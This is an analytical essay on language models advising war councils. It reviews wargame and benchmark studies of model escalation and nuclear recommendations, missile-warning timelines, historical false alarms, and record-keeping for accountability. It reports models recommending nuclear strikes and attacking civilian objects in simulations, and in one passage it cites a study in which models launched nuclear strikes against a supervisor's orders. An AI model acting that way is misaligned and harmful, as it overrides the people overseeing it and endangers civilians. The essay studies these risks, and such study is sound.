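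Game theory offers an explanation. A player who expects another round has a reason to keep the peace, because the opponent can retaliate later. That reason disappears in the last round, so a player who expects to be attacked in that round has less reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the start. Wars between states seldom have a known last round, since the enemy is usually still there afterwards. But officials often write deadlines into briefings, and a model may respond to a "now or never" deadline even when it is false.

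### Whether the prompt can restrain a model

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could reduce escalation. They ran Rivera's simulation from a peaceful start, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the model's temperature setting or a few dozen words of the prompt, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
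|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Prompt asks the model to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt asks for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Without any changes, the countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten runs, and with the de-escalation prompt they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because officials will use the models anyway and can learn to use them better.

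The experiment shows that a careless set-up can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be, but not that the changes improve advice. A model prompted for ways to de-escalate will presumably offer them even when an enemy is about to attack. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A lower temperature makes the model's most likely answer more common, so it would increase escalation wherever that answer was an attack.

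Wording can also change a model's choice by accident. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the opponent and win the game at once, with no possible retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

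GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every condition. But when Alpha was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese.

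Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons has stronger associations with their victims. Whatever the cause, an instruction that a staff officer might casually add more than doubled the number of recommended nuclear strikes. The high rates are less informative, because the game made a nuclear attack the winning move every time and left out nearly every reason against it.

### What moves a model towards war

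In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts about a proposed intervention affected a language model's readiness to invade. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated its readiness from 0 to 100. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, including a humanitarian intervention and the defence of a partner, and gave each of seven facts a high and a low value. This produced 640 cases, each run 100 times.

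The average rating was 35. Raising domestic support for the war from 25% to 65% added about 26 points, and raising the chance of a quick victory from at most 30% to at least 70% added about 23. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered the rating by roughly 5 to 10 points. A closing window of opportunity rarely mattered.

Civilian deaths had the least influence of the four costs, which Chupilkin calls concerning. This may be partly because the high figure for military deaths was at least ten times the low one, while civilian deaths ranged only from 5,000 to 10,000. Costs also mattered mainly when public support and the chance of victory were high. Chupilkin contrasts this with people, who are thought to care less about costs when they have public support. A simpler explanation is that the rating for an unpopular war with poor prospects was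 already so low that it had little room to fall.

Ministers know their own voters and mainly need help judging the enemy. A model that raises its rating because a war has domestic support may be repeating the ministers' political calculation to them as strategic advice.

Support and the chance of victory had similar effects on other models' ratings, except that a better chance of victory lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating. Average ratings ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o nearly always rejected the invasions, while GPT-4o mini, a similarly named model from the same company, seriously considered them.

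*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) scored legal and moral harm in 90 simulated conflicts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects, which international humanitarian law forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average value for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that advised a council throughout a war could suggest types of target in the third month that it had avoided in the first, and each new type may cross a threshold. But no military lawyers checked the models' choices, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

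### Asking for a recommendation

Two large benchmarks test models with thousands of single questions instead of a long game. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark (Jensen and others, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios and produced 66,000 question-and-answer pairs on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Elbaum and Panter report that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain.

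*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a position closer to an adviser's. In each of 76 escalation scenarios, researchers from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

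Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58% of answers) and nuclear use (1.9%), a combination that an average would not show.

The models' answers often changed from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A council that asked only once could therefore get a recommendation to make a nuclear threat when the next run would have produced the opposite advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. The added sentences made no significant difference for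 five of the eight models.

The choice of country mattered more. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use. The difference could still mislead a council that used a model to predict an enemy's actions, because a model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats may forecast one regardless of the latest intelligence.

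### From the game to the war council

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the design.

| Study | Role | What a nuclear strike achieved | How often GPT-5.2 chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | The question did not say | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Territory, at the risk of retaliation | Reached tactical use or higher in 1 of 6 games |
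| Payne, deadline | Leader | The same, with time running out | Reached tactical use or higher in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Adviser | Certain victory without retaliation | 100% of runs in English |

No single rate describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons, though the figures are not quite comparable because a game gives the model many chances to use a weapon and a question gives it one. The model's role does not explain the pattern, since the lowest and highest rates both come from studies in which it gave advice. The strike's results seem to matter more. A staff officer who describes an attack as safe and decisive may get the model to recommend it, much as Netanyahu's optimistic plan appealed to Trump.

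Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' training text is partly to blame. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training text. This explanation is plausible, but models from different companies behave very differently despite being trained on much the same books, so the later stages of training must matter as well.

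Panda and Reddie also object to treating these games as evidence about human crises. Payne largely agrees, calling the subject "machine psychology" and wanting researchers to check the models against known human behaviour before using them to study strategy. Payne has also answered the objection that a Cold War setting leads models to act out the Cold War. Each model kept its own style when playing either country, and the models behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. This is a good defence of the differences between the models, but the setting may still have made all of them more aggressive than they would be elsewhere.

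In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne responds to people who consider the simulations unrealistic by saying that models already advise human strategists, even though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. That is a good reason to study the models and to test them as advisers, with a staff that can question their answers and a leader who can reject them.

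As Payne expected, companies have since released newer versions of the models in the tournament, and these might behave differently. More capable models are not necessarily more restrained. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A council can't assume that the newest models are worse either, because even when versions were released within months of each other, the newer one was sometimes more restrained and sometimes less.

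Most of these tests also make the model choose from a fixed list of options. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. In those 12, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure or force held in reserve. On arms control, where the list offered only cooperation or refusal, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

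## How much time leaders have, and what AI does to it

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days from the morning President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American president who learns that Russian missiles are in the air may have seven minutes to respond. AI can shorten the analysis before a decision, but that helps only if analysis is what takes up the time.

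### Thirteen days over Cuba

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and analysts identified the missiles the next day. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, heard that evening but let the president sleep and told him on the morning of 16 October. Image-recognition software might have saved most of a day. The longer delay came earlier, when officials kept U-2s away from western Cuba for about five weeks for fear that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would shoot one down. The software couldn't have shortened that delay, because it would have had no photographs of the sites to analyze.

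Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days while his advisers argued about the response. On the first day he leaned towards an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a naval blockade that evening, but the group took the rest of the week to come round to it. A quicker briefing would not have replaced that discussion. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote in *Thirteen Days* that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different and far riskier course.

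Slow communication mattered more in the second week. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed a way to end the crisis, but his letter took about half a day to reach Kennedy through the American embassy in Moscow. Machine translation would have shortened the delay a little, and a direct line, which the two governments set up the following year, would have shortened it more.

### Seventeen days before the attack on Iran

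Seventeen days passed between Netanyahu's presentation in the Situation Room on 11 February 2026 and the first strikes on Iran. According to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026), the administration had originally planned to attack in late March or early April, after weeks of building public support. On Monday 23 February Netanyahu called Trump to say that Khamenei and his top advisers would meet in one place in Tehran on Saturday morning. A first CIA check supported the tip, and by Thursday the agency had fully confirmed it. Trump gave the final order at 3.38 pm on Friday, and bombs fell on Tehran eleven hours later.

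Faster analysis might have confirmed the tip by Tuesday and given Trump's advisers two more days with solid intelligence. But the deadline depended on Khamenei's schedule, and most of the advisers had already made up their minds. The haste did more damage to other preparations. An official told Axios that the administration had not made the public case for war as well as it could have, and the State Department had to improvise an evacuation for more than 1,500 Americans who asked for help. An AI system could have drafted an evacuation plan in an afternoon, but the main obstacle was secrecy, because carrying out the plan before the attack would have warned Iran.

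Trump could also have let the meeting pass. He would have lost a chance to kill Khamenei, but the original plan had not depended on it, and Rubio said afterwards that the operation "had to happen anyway". A language model might not have advised waiting, since some models become more aggressive under a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games.

### A missile warning, minute by minute

Long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out how the American government would spend those 30 minutes if the president wanted to fire back before the Russian warheads landed. The second column of the table shows his timeline, from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*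 (2019). The other two columns show the timeline if AI cut the checking from three minutes to one. All figures are minutes after the Russian launch.

| Step | Blair's timetable | AI gives the president more time | AI shortens the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Warning teams check the data | 1–4 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
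| A commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| The president decides | 10–17 | 8–17 | 8–15 |
| The president gives the order and proves their identity | 17–18 | 17–18 | 15–16 |
| The Pentagon transmits the order | 18–20 | 18–20 | 16–18 |
| Crews verify it and prepare the missiles | 20–22 | 20–22 | 18–20 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 22–27 | 20–25 |
| The first Russian warheads land | 27–30 | 27–30 | 27–30 |

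The same software can give the president nine minutes to decide instead of seven, or it can let the missiles launch two minutes earlier. Commanders would have good reason to want the earlier launch, because in Blair's timetable the last American missile leaves its silo just as the first Russian warheads may land. Any delay could mean losing missiles.

The table doesn't show that a shorter procedure would reduce the president's time to consider evidence from ground radars, which confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. AI can do little to bring this evidence forward, because the missiles first have to fly within range of the radars, about 3,000 miles according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). A president who can wait until minute 17 has at least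 two minutes to consider the radar evidence, while one who must decide by minute 15 may have none.

The Nautilus Institute (2026) reports, based on a redacted US Strategic Command instruction, that American doctrine for regional missile warnings already accepts the risk of some false warnings in return for more time to alert people.

Reaching the president and advisers takes five minutes, longer than the checking does, and AI can't make the advisers answer the phone. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real situations. Waiting for the secretary of state could easily use up the two minutes that AI had saved.

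Blair estimates that the president would have seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service says less than 10, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, says two or three at best. A missile from a nearby submarine could leave no time at all. It could land in 15 minutes, and in Blair's timetable it takes that long to get the first American missile out of its silo, not counting the president's decision. William Odom, a White House military aide, once took a call in the middle of the night about a missile from a submarine off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but he told his boss that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

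### A president can wait

All these limits apply only if a president wants to fire land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. Knight-Boyle points out that the president can instead wait for the attack to land before deciding how to respond. In Blair's own timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed.

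Odom opposed rapid launch in 1979. He wrote in a memo published by the National Security Archive that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recommended better warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications more likely to survive an attack, so that a president would lose less by waiting. It advised against giving up the option of a quick launch, because an enemy who knows that the United States can respond at once is less likely to attack. That may be so, but a president who wants to use that option must still decide within seven minutes. Forces that can survive an attack could give a president hours, provided the president can still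 reach them, while faster checking would add about two minutes.

### The American alarm of 3 June 1980

Warning teams spend time on checking because their systems often produce false alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats to North America. Four times they went on to a second-stage conference, which brought in more senior people. One of these was in November 1979, after somebody accidentally fed test data into the live system. They had never held a third-stage conference, which includes the president. These figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980).

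The fourth case began at about 2.26 am on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. After twelve minutes a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, and shortly after that it showed 220 that had supposedly landed. A flying command post took off in the Pacific. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Jimmy Carter, gives these times.

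Officers suspected an error from the beginning because no satellite or radar had detected a launch, and the missile counts on their displays followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. The cause was a faulty circuit at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses such warnings. NORAD constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and the circuit randomly replaced zeros with twos. The senior officers' conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real missile from Russia would have landed.

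Faster checking would have helped in this case, because simple software can compare a message with the sensor data behind it in a fraction of a second. But the software would have needed a direct connection to the sensors. An AI that read only NORAD's messages would have analysed 200 missiles that did not exist. The fix also needed checking, because the automatic safeguard NORAD installed after 3 June failed to stop the same fault three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The defence secretary told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

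### What depended on Stanislav Petrov

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a less dramatic account of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 than the popular one, in which one officer saved the world. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more, which the system classified as a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but pictures from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command centre above his that the alarm was false.

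Petrov had three other reasons for doubt:

- A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even though relations with the United States were very tense.
- The United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles.
- The system had entered service only the previous December, and false alarms were known to happen.

An investigation found that the software misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that clouds reflected sunlight straight at the sensor, which can happen near the autumn equinox.

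The computer had already sent the alarm to Petrov's superiors, so he could not have kept it from them. At least three more command centres, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it. Podvig thinks that even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have sought a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before firing, and Podvig calls a catastrophe "extremely unlikely".

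There are few records, mostly memoirs and interviews, so nobody can be sure what the General Staff would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command that autumn would have been dangerous in itself. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, still gives Petrov credit for courage. The satellites' designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people assess the data, and Petrov had to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong.

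A modern image classifier might have recognised the sunlight, but only if its developers had thought to include such cases in its training. Petrov's first two reasons came from general knowledge about how and why states start wars, rather than from the satellite. A language model could also supply that knowledge, but a system built to recognise rocket plumes could not.

The Soviet Union had less time than the United States to assess a warning, because it had no radars far forward of its borders. But its leaders were under less pressure to act on a warning, because they had built forces that could retaliate after an attack. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned the option of responding to reliable data about a launch. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

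### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Most crises give leaders days or hours to decide, and AI may even slow them down, because they have to work out whether to trust its advice. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered experts on technology and Asia to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely results. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

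Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect AI to create doubt about the enemy. A fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president might push the public to demand a tougher response before officials could show it was fake. And if American officials believed an AI was making China's decisions, they might not know whether an aggressive move was deliberate policy or a malfunction.

A single workshop with an imaginary product can't show how much time a real product would take up. Some of the questions came from unfamiliarity, and officials who had trained with a system for a year would ask fewer, though training would do less to reduce their doubts about the enemy. Delay can also be useful, as it was for Kennedy's advisers, if the assistant makes a council examine an option it would have skipped, but it is harmful if the enemy acts first.

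The opposite worry is that AI will speed up both sides until neither has time to deliberate. Suppose two hostile countries each need six hours to prepare an air strike, and each can see when the other begins. Each government then has six hours' warning in which to telephone the enemy, consult an ally or change its mind. To gain time, one country buys planning software that cuts its preparation to two hours, and the other soon does the same for the same reason. Each government now has only two hours' warning.

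AI therefore leaves a country's enemy less time if it helps the country prepare attacks sooner, but not if it only helps confirm warnings sooner. The same platform may do both, as Maven does for American commanders. An enemy who can't tell which use matters more has to assume it is preparing attacks. Luba Zatsepina, whose work appears in the policy briefs that Erskine collected, predicts that competition over AI in nuclear command will lead to an arms race and make decisions to use nuclear weapons less predictable.

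Benjamin Zala proposes limiting how AI-assisted warnings are used. He favours using them for arms control and for working out how forces should evade an attack. A mistaken order to evade is much easier to reverse than a mistaken launch. On 3 June 1980, for example, the bomber crews started their engines on a false alarm and went back to their barracks half an hour later. Zala also thinks AI could give leaders more time. Better detection of unusual patterns could make a state more confident that its forces would survive a first strike, leaving its government less reason to hurry.

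Zala's limits would be hard to enforce during an alarm. Once a president has seen a screen that gives a 90% chance of attack, no rule can stop that number from influencing the decision whether to launch. The limits would work better as a rule about which systems feed the president's briefing. Zala also recommends that rival states talk informally about red lines for AI in nuclear command, since a government that limits itself alone may fear falling behind.

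### Deciding in advance

Sometimes people have no time to decide. An anti-ship missile such as the Exocet flies just above the water at about 300 metres a second. If a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 80 seconds. Many warships therefore carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that can find, track and shoot at a missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoys that the battleship Missouri had released against an Iraqi missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

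Automated self-defence systems act on decisions people made in advance. How far they can escalate a war depends mainly on what they are allowed to shoot at. A gun that destroys incoming missiles seldom crosses an escalation threshold, but a system that also fires back at the base that launched them could attack another country's territory before any minister hears of the incident.

Ministers who approve such a system also approve its future mistakes. Suppose a system guards ships in a busy strait, has 50 encounters a day with aircraft and drones, and wrongly fires in one encounter out of 10,000. If ministers authorise it for 100 days, it will have 5,000 encounters, and the chance of at least one wrongful shot is:

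1 − 0.9999^5000 = 39%

If the authority expires after 10 days, the chance is about 5%.

The victims may also react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks therefore advises states not to replace people with machines that are no more accurate than the people.

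The Soviet Union considered fully automatic nuclear retaliation, often called the Dead Hand. Its Perimeter system used command missiles that could transmit a launch order directly to the silos if an attack had cut the normal links. According to Podvig, once leaders had given a preliminary command, a reserve command post could issue the order if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. In the 1980s officials discussed making this last step automatic during a crisis and telling the United States about it, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership.

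The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Even with the leadership gone, someone in the chain of command would have had to judge the situation before ordering a launch. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders more time, because they knew their forces could retaliate even if they themselves waited too long and died in the attack.

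## Who answers for the decision

A prime minister who escalates a war has to account for the decision, to parliament within days and perhaps to an inquiry years later. Most of that account depends on what advisers wrote at the time. If an AI system produced some of the advice, an investigator must be able to find out what it produced, what material officials gave it, and who decided to rely on it.

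Every way of holding leaders to account has gaps. Ministers give parliament their reasons, but MPs hear only what ministers choose to disclose. Government lawyers have to say which rule permits an attack, but they usually do so in confidence. Voters can remove a government, but they judge it on everything it has done. Tony Blair won the 2005 election two years after Britain joined the invasion of Iraq, though his majority fell by about 100 seats.

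Courts seldom get involved. In 2017 the High Court in London refused to let a former Iraqi general prosecute Blair for the crime of aggression, because English law contains no such crime. The International Criminal Court has been able to try leaders for aggression since 2018. But it can't try the leaders of countries that never joined the court, such as the United States, Israel and India, unless the UN Security Council refers the case.

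An inquiry can compare what ministers said in public with what their advisers told them in private, provided the papers still exist.

### What the Iraq Inquiry found

Britain set up the Iraq Inquiry in 2009 under John Chilcot, a retired civil servant. It reported in July 2016, thirteen years after the invasion and nine years after Tony Blair left office. The inquiry could not compel witnesses, but it had access to more than 150,000 government documents. It concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

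The inquiry's best-known finding is that the government presented the threat from Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, the group of intelligence chiefs and senior officials that agrees assessments for ministers, called the intelligence on those weapons "sporadic and patchy". That September Blair told the Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". In the foreword to a published dossier, he wrote that it had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry found that the committee should have told Blair that the intelligence did not justify such certainty. It could reach these findings because the committee's wording had survived.

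Some of the evidence was also false. That September MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had circulated reports from a new source that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. By February 2003, a month before the invasion, MI6 knew the source had been lying but did not tell Downing Street.

The inquiry also criticised how few ministers took part in the decisions. On 28 July 2002 Blair wrote to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." He had not agreed the note with his cabinet colleagues, and the inquiry judged that the note made it very difficult for Britain to withdraw its support later. The inquiry said a group of ministers should have discussed the policy at several later points, using advice agreed by officials from different departments.

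Peter Goldsmith, the attorney general, changed his legal advice as the invasion approached. His draft advice in January 2003 was that Britain needed a further Security Council decision. On 7 March he wrote that there was a "reasonable case" for going ahead without one, but that getting one would be legally safest. A week later he had decided that the better view was that an invasion would be lawful. This depended on Iraq having committed further serious breaches of its obligations, so his office asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair's private secretary replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view".

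On 17 March the cabinet saw a short statement of the legal case that Goldsmith had prepared for parliament, but not his advice of 7 March, which explained the doubts. The Commons approved the invasion the next day by 412 votes to 149. The inquiry called the way the government had settled the legal question "far from satisfactory", but gave no opinion on whether the war was legal.

The private secretary's letter recorded Blair's conclusion without his reasons, and the inquiry could not establish what grounds he had relied on. When nobody writes down the reasons for a human decision, it can be as opaque as people worry AI advice will be.

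### Keeping a record of AI advice

If a language model had drafted the 2002 assessments from MI6's reports, Chilcot's inquiry would have learned much less from the finished text, because it would have had no author to question. The table shows what officials would have to keep when a model does the drafting.

| What an inquiry needs to know | What showed it in the Iraq case | What officials would have to keep if a model helped |
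|---|---|---|
| How certain the advisers were | The Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments | The model's full answers, and every draft between them and the minister's text |
| What ministers and officials asked for | Letters and minutes | Every prompt, including those whose answers nobody used |
| Whether the evidence was sound | MI6's reports and its later findings about the source | The files the model searched, with each source's reliability and any later correction |
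| Who gave the advice | The names on the papers | The model's version, settings, standing instructions and test results |
| Who relied on it, and why | Cabinet minutes and the legal correspondence | The same papers, with a note of who accepted or overruled the model's advice |

The unused prompts matter because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model recommends an air strike in one run out of ten. An aide who wants a strike asks it 20 times and files one memo that recommends it. The chance of getting at least one such memo is:

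1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

An inquiry that found the memo but not the full log would take the memo for independent advice and would not learn that the model had usually advised something else.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, recommend thorough logs of a model's inputs and outputs. They also want governments to watch for changes to the underlying model, because a company's routine update could disrupt a system officials have built around that model. If the records don't identify the model version, an inquiry may test one that ministers never used.

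Investigators could learn more about how a model reached its advice by running the stored model again than by reading its visible reasoning, which is not a dependable account. If a model had written the Iraq assessment, they could have removed the lying source's reports and seen whether the assessment became more cautious. Repeating the test many times would have let them separate the effect of the reports from chance variation between runs. Investigators can't test a committee this way because its members can't forget reports they have read.

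This is possible only if somebody keeps the model, and the company that owns it may retire it long before an inquiry starts. In Erskine's collection of policy briefs, Ashley Deeks recommends contracts that let a defence ministry see a system's training data, training process and limitations. Such a contract should also require the company to preserve any version that contributed to advice on war, or to give the government a copy. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, warns that inefficient oversight could slow a state's decisions and weaken deterrence. That is a good reason to make the logging automatic rather than have officials fill in forms during a crisis.

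Leaders can avoid official record-keeping by using a private phone. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one of their phones had stored his number under someone else's name. Some of the messages were set to delete automatically. Müller and colleagues use the case to show what happens when officials adopt a public app without expert help. They also warn that if the official AI system is too awkward to use, a powerful user may turn to the free version. An inquiry might then never learn that the leader had consulted a model.

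### Whether nobody is responsible

A responsibility gap exists when a decision has done harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that an enemy will not retaliate. If its developers trained it carefully, the staff gave it the right files, and the minister had no way to check the prediction, each of them can blame someone else.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that institutions create gaps in responsibility, deliberately or through negligence, and that AI does not create them by itself. Filler is more worried that leaders will use a system's confidence scores and procedures as a "moral car wash" that makes violence feel technically authorised and spares them from taking responsibility for it. Erskine is similarly concerned that leaders will treat a system as if it could bear responsibility for them. She recommends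 that governments state explicitly that AI advice does not reduce the responsibility of political and military leaders.

Filler is largely right about decision support. A minister who can't check a prediction can still refuse to start a war on that basis. Whoever bought a system that nobody could check also made a choice, as did ministers who approved automated self-defence. Sometimes the advice will be wrong even though everyone acted reasonably. But this happens with human advisers too, and a government can compensate the victims even when nobody deserves blame.

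Sienknecht argues in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* that nobody can attribute a machine's decision to any one individual, because AI systems are opaque and so many people contribute to them. Her solution is proxy responsibility, in which a person or body agrees to answer for the decisions of a system that can't itself be held responsible. She proposes building an AI oversight body into the process for deciding whether to use force, so that particular people hold this responsibility before anything goes wrong.

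The Iraq case is a rough test of this idea. The Joint Intelligence Committee accepted ownership of the September dossier, so an expert body answered for its contents. But Blair wrote the foreword and made the claim that went furthest beyond the evidence. An oversight body could answer for whether an AI model was fit for its purpose, but not for what a prime minister later told parliament. It would also need the power to withdraw a model, since otherwise ministers could blame it for a system it couldn't stop.

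Müller, Sienknecht and colleagues look at the people who fit AI systems into government, and call them integrators. Integrators explain to developers what a war council needs, and to ministers what a model can't do. They may be project managers, engineers, lawyers or security specialists, and they are often the first to know that a system is unsuitable. But they rank far below the people who use it. A minister can overrule them or end their contracts, and integrators who expect this may keep quiet. A record of their warnings would protect them and help an inquiry, much as V.'s email about Hamas's rehearsals did after October 2023.

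Nobody can prove that advice to go to war was wrong overall, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but a later inquiry can check some of the claims behind the decision. After the 2003 invasion, for example, inspectors searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. If a council asks an AI model for specific predictions, such as whether an enemy will close a strait within a month, an inquiry can check those too.

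### Lessons from war crimes trials

Democracies usually hold officials to account through minutes and archives. Sarah Logan argued in 2025 that AI does not produce documents that show people how it reached a decision, so investigators need to look beyond government records. She proposed borrowing from international criminal law, an idea Erskine and Miller call "strikingly novel". Judges in that field often have to assign responsibility without a complete record and with the help of technology they don't fully understand.

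Her examples come from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sat from 1993 to 2017. She draws three practices from its trials:

- **Corroboration.** In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, forensic evidence from mass graves supported what survivors of the executions had said.
- **Contestability.** In the trial of Vujadin Popović and others, the defence called experts to attack the DNA methods that the prosecution had used to identify victims. The judges decided that the challenge had only strengthened the case that the DNA analysis was reliable.
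- **Authentication.** The tribunal accepted American satellite photographs of disturbed earth because it trusted where they came from, although the United States refused to let the court discuss how it had taken them.

An inquiry into AI advice could compare a model's assessment with other intelligence from the same week, and let rival experts question how officials had set the model up. Investigators would need sources that did not all depend on the same reports.

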